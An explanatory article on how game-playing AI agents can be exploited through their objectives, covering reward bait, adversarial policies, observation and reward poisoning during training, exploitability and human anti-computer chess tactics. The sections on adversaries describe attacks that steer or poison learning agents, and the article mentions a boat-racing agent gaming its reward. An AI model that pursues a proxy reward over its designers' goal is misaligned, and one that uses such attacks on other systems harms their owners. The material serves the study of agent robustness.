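# Exploiting game-playing AI through its objectives and preferred activities

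## What does it mean to exploit a game-playing AI through its objective?

A game-playing AI is a program that chooses moves to do as well as possible by some measure, such as games won, points scored or the rating it gives to a position. Researchers call the program an agent and the measure its objective. Examples include chess engines, Go programs, video-game agents and, more recently, language models that play games. Exploiting an agent through its objective means using knowledge of what it pursues to make it lose, waste its time or serve someone else's ends. An agent's preferred activities, which are the things it reliably does when it has a choice, can be used in the same way, whether or not they serve the designers' purpose. The party attempting this is the adversary, and the agent it targets is the victim.

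The subject belongs partly to computer security and partly to the study of how to specify objectives, because a badly chosen objective can do the same damage without an adversary.

### The parts of a game-playing agent

Noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) illustrates most of the vocabulary. Suppose a program, the agent, plays crosses. At each turn it observes the board and puts a cross in an empty square. At the end of the game it receives a number, the reward, which is 1 if it has won and 0 otherwise. The reward stands in for what the designers want, which in this game is simple enough for the reward to capture fully. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose a move on any given board. The rule may be a lookup table or, in larger games, a neural network, and it may include chance, so that the agent picks one square 70 percent of the time and another 30 percent.

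Most agents also keep a value estimate, a prediction of how well they will do from a given position. Here it is the chance of winning. One classic way to learn it starts with a table that gives 1 to every board with three crosses in a row, 0 to every board that is already lost or drawn, and 0.5 to every other board. The program plays many games, mostly choosing the move that leads to the board with the highest number. After a move chosen this way, it shifts the previous board's number part of the way towards the new board's number. If it shifts the number a tenth of the way, a board at 0.5 that led straight to a win goes to 0.55. Over many games, wins also raise the numbers of the earlier boards that led to them.

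In longer games rewards arrive at different times, and the usual objective is a discounted sum of them:

G = γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward one step from now, r₂ the reward two steps from now, and so on. The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less a later reward counts. (Textbooks usually leave the first reward undiscounted, which multiplies every total by the same factor and changes no choice.) Reinforcement learning is learning from these rewards by trial and error. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks on agents that learn this way, gives the standard definitions. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected sum, and the value of a position is the expected sum from there onwards.

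An agent can also use tree search, looking ahead through moves and replies before it chooses. The mathematician Claude Shannon (1950) described how a computer might do this in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*. His program scores a position by counting a queen as 9, a rook as 5, a bishop or knight as 3 and a pawn as 1. It takes off half a point for each badly placed pawn, adds a tenth of a point for each legal move, and subtracts the same total for the other side. The king counts as 200, more than everything else together, so that the score accounts for checkmate. The program assumes that the opponent will always choose the reply that lowers the score most. In Shannon's example, White has three moves and Black has three replies to each. Black's strongest replies leave White at +1, −7 and −6, so White plays the move that guarantees at least +1.

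Modern programs keep the idea but replace the handmade formula with learned parts. Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) describe the common template in *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*. The program simulates many lines of play from the current position. Each line follows positions already in the search tree until it reaches a new one, where a policy indicates which moves to prioritize and a value estimate scores the position. The program passes the score back up the line and updates its statistics for every move along it. After its allotted simulations, it uses those statistics to choose a move.

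The agent gains experience through self-play. It plays both crosses and noughts, so each improvement on one side gives the other a harder opponent. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, reached superhuman strength at chess, shogi and Go this way, without learning from human games. However, the agent practises on positions that its own style of play produces, so its value estimates for other positions may be poor.

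### Why an objective gives an adversary a handle

An objective makes an agent's choices predictable. Anyone who knows what the agent maximises, and roughly how far ahead it looks, can often work out which option it will score highest, and therefore choose, without reading its code. The adversary then has to arrange the situation so that this option is also the one that suits them. A program that moved at random would play badly, but an adversary couldn't lure it this way because its moves wouldn't depend on their scores.

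A program that applied Shannon's formula while searching only one move ahead would capture a pawn with its queen whenever that was the largest gain available, even if the pawn was guarded. The capture adds 1 to its score, and the recapture that subtracts 9 comes one move after the search ends. An opponent who knew the formula and the search depth could deliberately leave guarded pawns for it to take. Shannon saw this problem and wanted the formula applied only to quiet positions, with no exchange in progress.

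In some games, however, predictability alone does no harm. A program that plays noughts and crosses perfectly can publish its objective, its policy and its next move and still never lose. The same holds in principle for perfect play in chess, where, as Shannon pointed out, every position is either a forced win for one side or a draw. To exploit a program in such games, an adversary needs a flaw in its objective or its estimates. The objective may reward things that have little to do with the result its owner cares about, or the agent may pursue the right objective with faulty estimates. In games where players move at the same time or hide their cards, predictability is itself a flaw.

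A small calculation shows how the objective can be the opening. An agent moves through a level whose finish lies twelve steps away. Reaching the finish pays 10 and ends the game. Near the start is a coin worth 1, which reappears, so that the agent can collect it every second step for ever. The discount is 0.9 per step. Going straight to the finish is worth

10 × 0.9¹² = 2.82.

Staying with the coin pays 1 after two steps, 1 after four, 1 after six and so on, which is worth

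0.9² + 0.9⁴ + 0.9⁶ + … = 0.81 / (1 − 0.81) = 0.81 / 0.19 = 4.26.

An agent that maximises this objective correctly therefore keeps collecting the coin and never finishes, because after each coin it faces the same choice with the same numbers. Finishing would be the better choice only if the reward for it were more than about 15.1, which is 4.26 divided by 0.9¹².

Changing the discount does not fix the design. A more patient agent gives more weight to the finish, but also to the endless supply of coins. At a discount of 0.99, the coins are worth 49.3 and the finish 8.9. An impatient agent gives almost no weight to the finish, which is twelve steps away. The finish does best relative to the coins at a discount of about 0.913, but even then its reward would have to exceed 14.9 for the agent to prefer it.

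Suppose the level has no coin and an adversary, perhaps a rival in the same race, may add one. The adversary cannot change the agent or the reward for finishing. Without a coin, the agent goes to the finish, as its designers intended. A reappearing coin worth 0.67 is enough to keep the agent from finishing, since 0.67 × 4.26 = 2.86. The original coin still does this even if it is three steps out of the agent's way. A coin that does not reappear is much less effective, because the agent picks it up, loses two steps and carries on to the finish.

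Bait here means anything placed in an agent's path because the agent's objective or preferences will draw it there. Bait can also arise by accident. For example, a boat-racing agent circled for bonus points and never completed its course, even though no adversary was involved.

### Distracting, misleading and manipulating

An adversary may want to distract, mislead or manipulate its victim. Distracting an agent means getting it to spend its effort elsewhere, as when a rival drops the coin and drives on to the finish. Misleading it means getting it to misjudge its own position, as when a Go program predicts a certain win and then loses when the score is counted. Manipulating it means getting it to do something specific that the adversary wants, as when someone alters the rewards during training until the agent learns the policy the adversary chose.

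The two respond differently to a stronger agent. The agent in the coin example correctly estimates value under its own objective, so deeper search or longer training would only make it collect coins more reliably. Misleading an agent depends on errors in its estimates, so an agent with better estimates is harder to mislead. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) trained a program to beat one particular AlphaZero-style Go agent and found such an error. The program learned to reach board positions that the victim's network evaluated as a sure win for the victim but that the computer rules scored as a win for the adversary. Human players would have removed the dead stones and awarded the victim the game, so the flaw depended a good deal on how computers score Go. Giving the victim more time to search made the exploit slower to find but did not prevent it.

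Manipulating a game-playing AI does not necessarily lower its score. Wu and colleagues describe an experiment on the arcade game Space Invaders in which the researchers altered the images that reached a DQN agent, an early kind of deep-learning game player, to make it follow a policy of their choosing. The agent's score improved and came close to the average of Rainbow, a stronger successor, but whoever controlled the images now controlled its moves. A test that checks only for falling scores would miss this manipulation.

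The aims can also overlap, since bait that wastes a victim's time may bring it to the square where the adversary needs it.

### What an adversary may control

How much an adversary can achieve depends on what it can control. Wu and colleagues list five targets in a learning agent: the environment, the observations, the rewards, the actions and the policy itself. A more recent review in *RoAd-RL* (2026) also finds weak points at every stage from training to use. Tampering with an agent's actions or its network is closer to ordinary computer intrusion. For games, the interesting cases are attacks on the environment, observations and rewards, along with the case that requires the least access, in which the adversary is another player and controls only its own legal moves.

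*Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) studied an adversary of that modest kind in games between simulated robots. In one game, a runner tries to reach a line and a blocker tries to stop it. The adversary played the blocker against a runner that was already trained and no longer learning. It could not inspect the runner's network or directly alter its observations. But because the runner's policy was fixed, the runner was effectively part of the environment. This turned the two-player game into a one-player game that the adversary could learn to play with ordinary reinforcement learning.

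Training the blocker took less than 3 percent of the steps used to train its victim, the runner. The blocker never stood up. It lay on the ground in contorted positions and won 86 percent of its games, while a normal blocker won 47 percent. When the researchers hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner won 99 percent of the time, so the blocker had been winning through what the runner observed, with hardly any physical obstruction. A policy that makes a particular victim fail using moves the game allows is called an adversarial policy. The adversary learned by playing against the victim, without being given a description of its objective, so keeping an objective secret protects an agent much less than one might hope. The later and better-known attacks on superhuman Go programs use the same idea.

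An adversary with somewhat more power can change the layout of the environment, as the rival does with the coin. *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation* (2025) studies an adversary limited to lasting changes that could also have arisen in the original environment. Because the changes last, the adversary can make them in advance and then do nothing more. The restriction makes the attack realistic and hard to notice. The same change might also come about by chance, because the environment where an agent works always differs a little from the one where it trained.

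Most research has studied adversaries that alter the agent's observations. The adversary adds small disturbances to the image or numbers the agent receives, and the agent responds sensibly to false information. This attack is powerful but hard to carry out, because the adversary needs access to the agent's input during the game. Gleave and colleagues give the example of financial markets, where a trader can place orders that appear in a rival program's data but cannot change a third party's orders. However, the adversary may not need the exact victim to prepare the disturbances. Wu and colleagues cite experiments in strategy games in which disturbances built against one learning algorithm also worked against agents trained with another.

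Rewards are the most direct thing to control, because they define what the agent learns to pursue. Changing them works mainly while the agent is still learning, because a changed reward no longer affects its behaviour once its designers freeze the policy. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) summarises work in which altered rewards led Q-learning agents, which estimate the value of each action in each position, to adopt the policy the attacker had picked. In problems small enough to write out as a table, the number of steps this takes grows only polynomially with the number of positions, so a larger problem offers less protection than its size suggests.

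*Reinforcement Learning under Threats* (Gallego, Naveiro and Rios Insua, 2018) describes a simple game in which an adversary controls the rewards. An agent chooses between two identical boxes, one holding a positive reward and the other a negative one. The adversary keeps a running estimate of how often the agent chooses each box and puts the positive reward in the less popular one. Suppose the estimate starts at 0.5 for each box and the adversary gives one fifth of the weight to the latest choice. If the agent takes the first box, the estimate becomes 0.6 to 0.4 and the positive reward goes into the second. If the agent then comes to prefer the second box, the reward moves back. Any steady preference loses, even though the adversary uses no other information about the agent. An ordinary Q-learner, which doesn't account for the adversary, fails to reach the best result. The paper's version,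 which also learns to predict the adversary, reaches it because the adversary's rule is predictable.

### Exploitability

Game theory has an exact measure of how much an adversary could gain, at least for two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Every finite game of this kind has a value, written v*, which is the average result that a player can guarantee by playing perfectly. For any policy π there is also a best response, b(π), the opponent's strategy that does it the most damage. The exploitability of one player's policy is the difference, in the notation of Timbers and colleagues:

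δ(π) = v* − v(π, b(π))

The last term is what the player earns on average against the best response. *Anticipatory Fictitious Play* (2022) defines exploitability equivalently, as the value of the game minus the policy's worst-case payoff. A policy with zero exploitability still earns the value of the game even if the opponent knows the policy completely.

In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss, the value of the game is 0, and the only way to guarantee it is to choose randomly, giving each hand a one-third chance. Consider a player who throws rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. An opponent who always throws paper wins half the rounds, ties a quarter and loses a quarter, so the player averages −0.5 + 0.25 = −0.25 a round. The player would average 0 against an opponent who always throws rock and 0.25 against one who always throws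 scissors. Paper is therefore the best response, and the player's exploitability is 0 − (−0.25) = 0.25. A player who always throws rock has an exploitability of 1.

An adversary can often estimate the best response by watching its opponent play. *Nonparametric Strategy Test* (2023) gives the example of an opponent who has thrown rock 25 times, paper 60 times and scissors 15 times in a hundred rounds. If those frequencies hold, always playing scissors earns an average of 0.60 − 0.25 = 0.35 a round. But frequencies leave out the order of moves. A player who keeps repeating rock, paper, scissors in that order has perfectly balanced frequencies, yet loses every round to anyone who spots the pattern. Always playing scissors is also risky, because it is as exploitable as a strategy can be, and an opponent who has only pretended to favor paper can switch to rock.

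The measure is hard to compute for large games. An exact best response requires a pass through the whole game, and Timbers and colleagues put two-player no-limit Texas hold'em poker at about 10¹⁶⁰ decision points and Go at about 10¹⁷⁰. They instead train an approximate best response and see how much it wins, which gives a lower bound. A large win proves a weakness, but a failure to win may only mean that the training was too short or got stuck. In chess, for instance, their method beat an early version of their agent but not the later ones, and they suspected that the adversary never won a first game from which to learn.

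The measure is also crude in games such as chess. Timbers and colleagues note that a strong player whom one line of play can beat is exactly as exploitable as a player who always resigns. They suggest also looking at how much training an adversary needs to find the winning line, which seems more useful for questions about security. Li and colleagues point out that AlphaZero-style search, which excels where both players see the whole board, cannot minimise exploitability in games with hidden cards such as poker.

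Exploitability also depends on which payoffs go into the formula. By its own objective, the agent in the coin example loses nothing to the rival who drops the coin, since it collects 4.26 instead of 2.82. Its owner wanted it to win the race, so the owner has to compute exploitability with race results as the payoffs. By that measure, an agent that loses to anyone who drops a coin is as exploitable as one that always resigns.

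## How did game-playing AI become prominent?

Game-playing programs became famous through a series of public results, from chess in 1997 to the board game Stratego in 2025. Their designers built some to maximise the result of the game itself and others to maximise a stand-in, such as points or material.

| Year | Game | System | Objective | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Chess | Deep Blue | Handmade evaluation score | Beat Garry Kasparov with 2 wins, 1 loss and 3 draws |
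| 2013–2015 | Atari video games | DQN | Gains in score, each counted as 1 | Passed 75% of a human tester's score on 29 of 49 games |
| 2016 | Go | AlphaGo | Chance of winning | Beat Lee Sedol 4–1 |
| 2017 | Two-player poker | Libratus | Low exploitability | Won about 1.77 million in chips from four professionals |
| 2018 | Chess, shogi and Go | AlphaZero | Expected result | Beat the chess program Stockfish 155–6, with 839 draws |
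| 2019 | Six-player poker | Pluribus | Low regret in self-play | Beat professionals over 10,000 hands |
| 2019 | Dota 2 | OpenAI Five | Winning, plus gold, kills and buildings | Beat the world champions 2–0 |
| 2019 | StarCraft II | AlphaStar | Winning, plus following human openings | Ranked above 99.8% of active players |
| 2022 | Diplomacy | Cicero | Game score, less a penalty for unhuman play | Finished in the top 10% of an online league |
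| 2025 | Stratego | Ataraxos | Winning | Beat Pim Niemeijer 15–1, with 4 draws |
| 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games | GPT-6.2 Astra | Unstated; the model must infer it | 100% on an adapted setup, 70.3% on the standard one |

### Why researchers chose games

In 1950, Shannon gave four reasons for starting with chess: the allowed moves and the goal are sharply defined, the problem is neither trivial nor hopeless, people generally think that playing well takes thought, and the game's separate squares and moves suit a digital computer. The first reason has probably lasted best, because the rules determine what a program may do and the result shows whether it did well. Success is much harder to judge for a program that gives advice.

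Fast simulation became just as important once programs began to learn from experience. An agent that learns by trial and error can need millions of games, which a computer can run quickly and where failure does no harm. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) describe a Stratego simulator that runs millions of moves a second in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*. Their program, Ataraxos, played 163 million games against itself in a week, which would take a person playing ten games a day about 45,000 years. The researchers expect their method to carry over to other decisions for which someone can build a fast, accurate simulator, but many everyday decisions don't meet that condition.

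Games also let laboratories compare results. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes how the Arcade Learning Environment of 2013 standardized the emulator and set of actions across many Atari games. It also describes an exception, BASALT, a 2022 set of Minecraft tasks that are too hard to specify with a written reward, so people judge them by comparing attempts.

### Chess and Atari

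IBM's Deep Blue applied Shannon's scheme with an evaluation formula that weighed about 8,000 features of a position and special chips that let it examine up to 200 million positions a second. In May 1997 it beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, who had beaten an earlier version the year before.

Deep Blue's score was only a proxy for winning, but deep search made up for many of the score's faults. Offering Deep Blue a guarded pawn didn't work, because its search found the recapture and looked far beyond it. To exploit the score, an opponent had to find a plan whose benefits lay past the end of the search and outside the 8,000 features the score used.

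DeepMind's DQN, which appeared in 2013, learned to play Atari games from the screen and the score. For each action it kept an estimate of future reward, and it took the action with the highest estimate, apart from a small share of random ones. After each action it moved the estimate towards

r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

where r is the reward just received, γ is the discount, and the last term is the highest estimate among the actions available next. Suppose the agent estimates a shot at 2.0, receives a reward of 1, and estimates its best next action at 1.5. With a discount of 0.99, the target is 1 + 0.99 × 1.5 = 2.485, so the estimate for that shot goes up.

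The first version played seven games. By 2015 the same program, with the same settings, had learned 49. It passed 75 percent of a professional tester's score on 29 of them, but scored nothing on Montezuma's Revenge, where a player has to make a long series of correct moves before earning any points.

DeepMind counted every gain in score as +1 and every loss as −1 so that the same settings would work for every game. In Ms. Pac-Man, a dot worth 10 points and a ghost worth 200 therefore brought the same reward. The agent was maximising a proxy for the score, which was itself a proxy for skill.

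### AlphaGo and AlphaZero

Go offers about 250 moves a turn, against about 35 in chess, and nobody had a good formula for judging a Go position. DeepMind's AlphaGo learned both things that it lacked. It trained a policy network on about 30 million positions from strong human games, improved the network through self-play, and trained a value network to predict the winner from a position. Its search then divided its effort among the moves by a rule that, in simplified form, sends the next simulation to the move with the highest

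Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

Here Q is the move's average result so far, P is the probability the policy network gives the move, N is the number of simulations through the position, and n is the number through this move. The constant c sets how much the search explores.

The rule makes the search efficient but can make it overlook strong replies. Suppose results run from 0 for a loss to 1 for a win, c is 5, and the opponent's best-looking reply averages 0.4. The policy network gives another reply a probability of one in 10,000, and that reply has no simulations yet, so its Q starts at 0. The search first tries it when 5 × 0.0001 × √N exceeds 0.4, which takes 640,000 simulations of that one position. A position several moves deep rarely gets so many. If the policy network has misjudged the reply, the search may not correct the error until the opponent plays it.

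In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, by four games to one. Lee won his one game with a move that AlphaGo had hardly considered. AlphaGo maximised its chance of winning and gave no weight to the margin, so when it was ahead it would give up points to make the win safer. Commentators who called those moves slack were judging them by the margin.

AlphaGo's successor, AlphaZero, did not learn from human games. In 1,000 games against Stockfish, a leading chess program, it won 155 and lost 6. It examined about 60,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million or so, so its advantage came from better judgement. AlphaZero was less general than it appears, because, as *Learning to Play* (2026) points out, its designers had to build the network's input and output layers by hand for each game.

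### Poker

Predictability is a weakness in poker, so Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University designed Libratus to be hard to exploit. It played trillions of simulated hands against itself and, for each decision, kept a running total, called regret, of how much better each alternative would have done. In the basic form of the method, if the regrets are 6 for calling, 2 for raising and −1 for folding, the program next calls three quarters of the time, raises one quarter of the time and never folds. With two players, the average of all the strategies it has used approaches one that no opponent can beat in the long run.

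In January 2017 the poker program Libratus played 120,000 hands of no-limit Texas hold'em against four leading professionals and finished $1,766,250 ahead in play money. That was about $14.70 a hand, with a big blind (the larger forced bet) of $100. Libratus recomputed its strategy in finer detail as each hand developed, and each night it computed better responses to the bet sizes its opponents had used most to exploit gaps in its strategy.

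Pluribus, by Brown and Sandholm with Facebook, extended the approach to six-player poker in 2019. The guarantee no longer applies there, because several opponents can hurt a player without any of them playing better, and a strategy from one equilibrium may not work against opponents who play another. Pluribus still beat the professionals by about five big blinds per hundred hands, after an adjustment for luck. Its safety against a determined adversary is therefore supported only by its record in play, which is weaker evidence than Libratus had.

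### Team games, strategy and negotiation

Dota 2 is a video game for two teams of five, and a match usually lasts most of an hour. An agent that learned only from the final result would get one signal after about 20,000 decisions. OpenAI therefore gave its program, OpenAI Five, additional rewards for gold, kills and destroyed buildings, and subtracted the other team's rewards. Five copies of one network, each controlling a character, chose actions several times a second without tree search. In April 2019 they beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0, in a version of the game with only 17 of the more than 100 characters.

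Such extra rewards make learning possible, but they also give an agent goals other than winning. OpenAI reduced this problem by rewarding events that usually accompany winning. The correlation was strong enough for its agent to beat champions, but champions play to win and have little reason to spend a match testing whether the agent would pursue gold at the expense of winning.

AlphaStar, DeepMind's agent for the strategy game StarCraft II, began by imitating human games and then trained in a league of agents, some of which were trained only to find weaknesses in the others. By late 2019 it ranked above 99.8 percent of active players on the game's official online ladder.

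Self-play alone was not enough for Diplomacy, because its seven players negotiate in private and an agent that has only played itself doesn't know how people bargain. Meta's Cicero (2022) combined a language model with a planning program. The planner chose moves that did well against predicted human behaviour, with a penalty for straying far from what people do, and the language model wrote messages consistent with those moves. In 40 online games, Cicero scored more than twice the human average. Clubic's *Après les échecs et le Go, l'IA fait tomber Stratego* notes that Cicero's creator still described it as human-level. The article also lists bridge as not fully mastered, since the program that beat world champions in 2022 played without the bidding.

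### Stratego

Each Stratego player secretly arranges 40 pieces in one of more than 10³³ possible ways, whereas a two-player hold'em opponent has one of 1,326 hands. The poker methods become unworkable at Stratego's scale.

DeepMind's DeepNash made the first large advance in 2022. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that DeepNash won the great majority of its games against existing programs without having trained against any of them. Most of its few losses to one program, Celsius1.1, came when Celsius1.1 gambled on early captures with a high-ranking piece. The gamble usually failed, but even a perfect strategy would lose some of those games because it guarantees only an average result. Against people, DeepNash reached third place on the Gravon site, according to *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024).

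Ataraxos went further than DeepNash, and Clubic puts the cost of a full training run at under $8,000, compared with several million dollars to reproduce DeepNash's. One of its networks arranges the pieces, another proposes moves and predicts the result, and a third predicts the opponent's hidden pieces. Before each move, the program samples possible arrangements from those predictions, plays out candidate moves for up to 40 turns, makes the moves that did best more likely, and picks one at random according to the new probabilities. In the match, this took about 1.26 seconds a move.

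The randomness is essential, but it was hard to preserve. Sokota and colleagues penalised the program during training for becoming too predictable and relaxed the penalty gradually. When they relaxed it too fast, the program improved quickly at first, then lost its variety and often became easy to exploit. Ataraxos's search also assumes that the opponent plays as Ataraxos would. Because people don't, the researchers randomly switched off parts of the guessing network during training, a standard way to help a network handle unfamiliar input.

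In July 2025 Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion with more than 600 weeks at the top of the rankings. It won 15, lost 1 and drew 4, a score of 85 percent with draws counted as half a win. At the world championship that August it won 38 of 40 games against attendees. The paper appeared in *Nature* on 1 October 2026.

### Games that a model has not practised

All these systems trained for the games they played, at best using the same method for several games. NYU's *Why AI Still Can’t Beat a New Video Game* raises this objection to most of the famous results. The objection is old, and by 1992 Barney Pell had written Metagamer, which could play any of a family of chess-like games from a description of the rules. Stanford University later organised competitions in general game playing. However, the programs got the rules in a formal language, which a person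 picking up an unfamiliar video game usually doesn't get.

Julian Togelius of New York University and his colleagues argue that language models can't do what that person does. When a model is given a game it has not seen, they write, "the result is almost certain failure". Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games* describes the test they propose, in which a model must play any of the top 100 games on Steam or the iOS App Store after only as much practice as a human would need. The article adds that one curiosity-driven agent needed about 37 hours of continuous play to finish a game, while people usually work out even unfamiliar mechanics in under 10 hours.

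ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that the nonprofit ARC Prize launched in March 2026, tests part of this ability. Its abstract, turn-based games come without instructions, so players have to discover the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. The leading models scored under 1 percent at the launch. GPT-5.6 Sol later reached 7.8 percent, which the newsletter writer Alberto called both scandalously bad and scandalously good in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 percent. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7 percent in September on the standard setup and 99.9 percent on an adapted one. It used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 percent of levels. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 and 100 percent on the two setups, according to results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

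The two setups differ in what the model can retain. The standard one lets it carry forward selected notes. The adapted one also preserves its reasoning between actions and condenses long histories. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports criticism that the high score depends on this software, which it describes as unavailable to rival developers. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet rules out software built for the benchmark but accepts general settings that every customer can use. His distinction seems right, since a human player also remembers their reasoning from the previous move. A score of 70.3 percent is already far from almost certain failure.

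So the general claim by Togelius and colleagues is now false, at least for short puzzle games. Their own test is broader because it uses popular commercial games, which involve quick reactions, long stories and goals that are hard to state. ARC Prize cautions that its closed, predictable games don't reproduce the open-ended world. *AI GameStore* (2026), a study of 100 games modelled on App Store and Steam charts, found in February that the best models scored under 10 percent of the human average on most of them. But that was before scores rose on ARC-AGI-3, so the result is poor evidence about the models of November. We still don't know how those models would do on the Steam test.

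### Why public matches encouraged people to look for weaknesses

Public matches give people a financial incentive to find a program's faults. Kasparov and Lee played for large prizes, and the four poker professionals who faced Libratus divided $200,000 according to their results. The professionals compared notes in the evenings to look for weaknesses in its play. Niemeijer received $1,000 plus $100 for each win and $50 for each draw, for a total of $1,300.

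The rules of a match determine how good a test it is. Kasparov had six games and couldn't study Deep Blue's earlier ones, and IBM's team could adjust the program between games. Sokota and colleagues told Niemeijer that Ataraxos would not adapt to him, and spread the games over three weeks so that he could prepare. Vincent de Boer, a three-time world champion, considered these conditions a large handicap for the program. The handicap makes the result more impressive, but 20 games against one expert are far fewer than the millions that an adversary can play while learning.

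Open trials let more people look for ways to beat an AI. After beating OG, OpenAI let the public play OpenAI Five online for a few days. It won 99.4 percent of 7,257 competitive games, and the 42 losses came from just 29 of the 3,193 teams, some of which had found a way to win more than once. Publishing games and programs lets people keep looking after the event. Niemeijer's games are online in the Ataraxos game archive, with a link to the code, and anyone can download a superhuman Go program such as KataGo and play against it for as long as they like.

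## How have human players led strong game programs astray?

For about a decade after Deep Blue's match, chess programs calculated better than any human player, yet grandmasters who understood how the programs chose their moves could still sometimes beat them. They used what players called anti-computer tactics, picking moves for their effect on the program's search and scoring, even if a strong human would punish them. These tactics worked when the program's scoring formula misjudged a position and its search stopped too early to correct the mistake. Similar methods later worked on agents that had learned through self-play, because those agents made mistakes in situations that had rarely or never come up in games against themselves.

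### The horizon effect

Shannon's formula is a simple evaluation function, the part of a chess engine that gives a numerical score to the position at the end of each line of search. The search usually stops long before checkmate, so later events affect the engine's choice only if the score reflects them.

Suppose an engine counts material with Shannon's values and looks exactly five half-moves ahead, a half-move being one move by one side. Material is level. The engine can take a pawn with its queen, or it can make a quiet move that keeps the score at 0. If it takes the pawn, play can continue like this:

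| Half-move | Play | Engine's material score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The engine's queen takes a pawn | +1 |
| 2 | The opponent's pawn move closes the queen's only way back | +1 |
| 3 | The engine brings out a knight | +1 |
| 4 | The opponent clears a line for a rook | +1 |
| 5 | The engine brings out a bishop | +1 |
| 6 | The rook attacks the queen | +1 |
| 7 | The engine has no safe square for the queen and moves something else | +1 |
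| 8 | The rook takes the queen | −8 |

The search ends after the fifth half-move, when the engine is a pawn ahead, so it scores the capture at +1 and the quiet move at 0. The engine takes the pawn and loses the game. A search of eight half-moves would score the capture at −8 and reject it. Most engines follow Shannon's advice and extend their search until no captures are pending, but that wouldn't help here because nothing is under attack after the fifth half-move.

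Hans Berliner, a computer scientist and former world correspondence chess champion, named this the horizon effect in 1973. He pointed out that engines often make things worse once their search finds the loss. At half-move 5, the engine in the example searches as far as half-move 9 and finds that it will lose its queen, so its ordinary moves all score −8. Suppose it can also give up a bishop with check. The opponent spends half-move 6 taking the bishop, which delays everything else by two half-moves, so the queen is lost at half-move 10, just outside the search. This line scores 1 − 3 = −2, the best available, so the engine gives up the bishop. Then it loses the queen as well and stands at −11.

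Human players therefore needed slow plans whose benefits came beyond the program's search horizon. Faster hardware extended that horizon only slowly, since each extra half-move multiplies the number of possible lines by the number of legal moves.

### Kramnik against Deep Fritz

In October 2002 the world champion, Vladimir Kramnik, played eight games in Bahrain against Deep Fritz, a program from the German company ChessBase. The programmers froze the code before the match and gave Kramnik a copy to practise against for several months. Kasparov had neither advantage when he played Deep Blue. With a private copy, an opponent can test how the program responds to an idea before trying it in a match.

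In his notes on the first game, the grandmaster Karsten Mueller (2002) expected Kramnik to aim for closed positions, in which pawns block the lines and computers have trouble identifying what matters. But Kramnik mainly relied on exchanging queens early, which he managed in each of the first three games. According to Time (2002), this reduced his risk of miscalculating and steered play towards the long manoeuvring of the endgame, where people were still better than machines.

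Exchanging queens deepens an engine's search only slightly, even though fewer pieces mean fewer moves to consider. An engine that prunes perfectly, skipping replies that cannot affect its choice, examines roughly b^(d/2) positions to look d half-moves ahead when each side has b moves. If it examines a billion positions, it reaches about 11.7 half-moves when each side has 35 moves and about 13.8 when each has 20. Two extra half-moves make little difference against a plan that takes thirty moves, and without queens there are fewer sudden tactics for the search to find.

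In the second game of Kramnik's 2002 match against Fritz, the players traded queens by move 8, and on move 12 Fritz moved a bishop back to its starting square. According to ChessBase's *Kramnik Squeezes the Machine to Win Game 2* (2002), Fritz had calculated that Kramnik's best move was to retreat a knight, and that it would then repeat its own move and settle for a draw. This kind of search scores the opponent's options with the program's own evaluation function, so in effect it assumes that the opponent evaluates the position the same way. Kramnik judged the position differently, so he kept his knight where it was and continued to improve his position. Fritz resigned after 57 moves.

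In the third game, Fritz had the better position after the opening, and the exchange of queens left Kramnik with damaged pawns. But those pawns could be attacked only by slow manoeuvring, which Kramnik correctly judged to be beyond the program. ChessBase's *Kramnik Fights Back to Win Game 3, Leads 2.5-0.5* (2002) describes how he took control of the centre with his rooks and reached a winning pawn endgame, and attributes the result to computers' known weakness in long-range endgame planning. Kramnik said afterwards that many of his ideas had been "too abstract" for the machine. He had accepted a position that was slightly worse by ordinary standards because this opponent couldn't exploit it.

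After four games Kramnik led 3–1. Fritz's team then used two rest days to change the program's openings, and ChessBase reports that it kept the queens on the board in the next two games. Kramnik lost both. He blundered in the fifth, and in the sixth he sacrificed a knight for an attack, a poor idea against a program that defends accurately, and resigned in a position he could have held. Two short draws made the final score 4–4. Fritz's operators had kept it out of the positions where planning mattered most, without teaching it to plan an endgame.

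Anti-computer tactics can also hurt the player who uses them. In 1997 Kasparov chose odd openings to take Deep Blue out of its stored opening moves, and he later wrote that playing anti-computer chess had also meant playing against his own style. Kramnik did better partly because quiet positions without queens already suited him.

### Nakamura against Rybka

In 2008 the American grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura beat Rybka, the strongest engine of the time, in an online game with three minutes per side. His method relied on the fifty-move rule, which lets a player claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. People often say the engine gave away material to avoid a draw, but Sam Copeland, who watched these games live, gives a somewhat different account in *Hikaru Nakamura Crushes Computer In Blitz Chess*.

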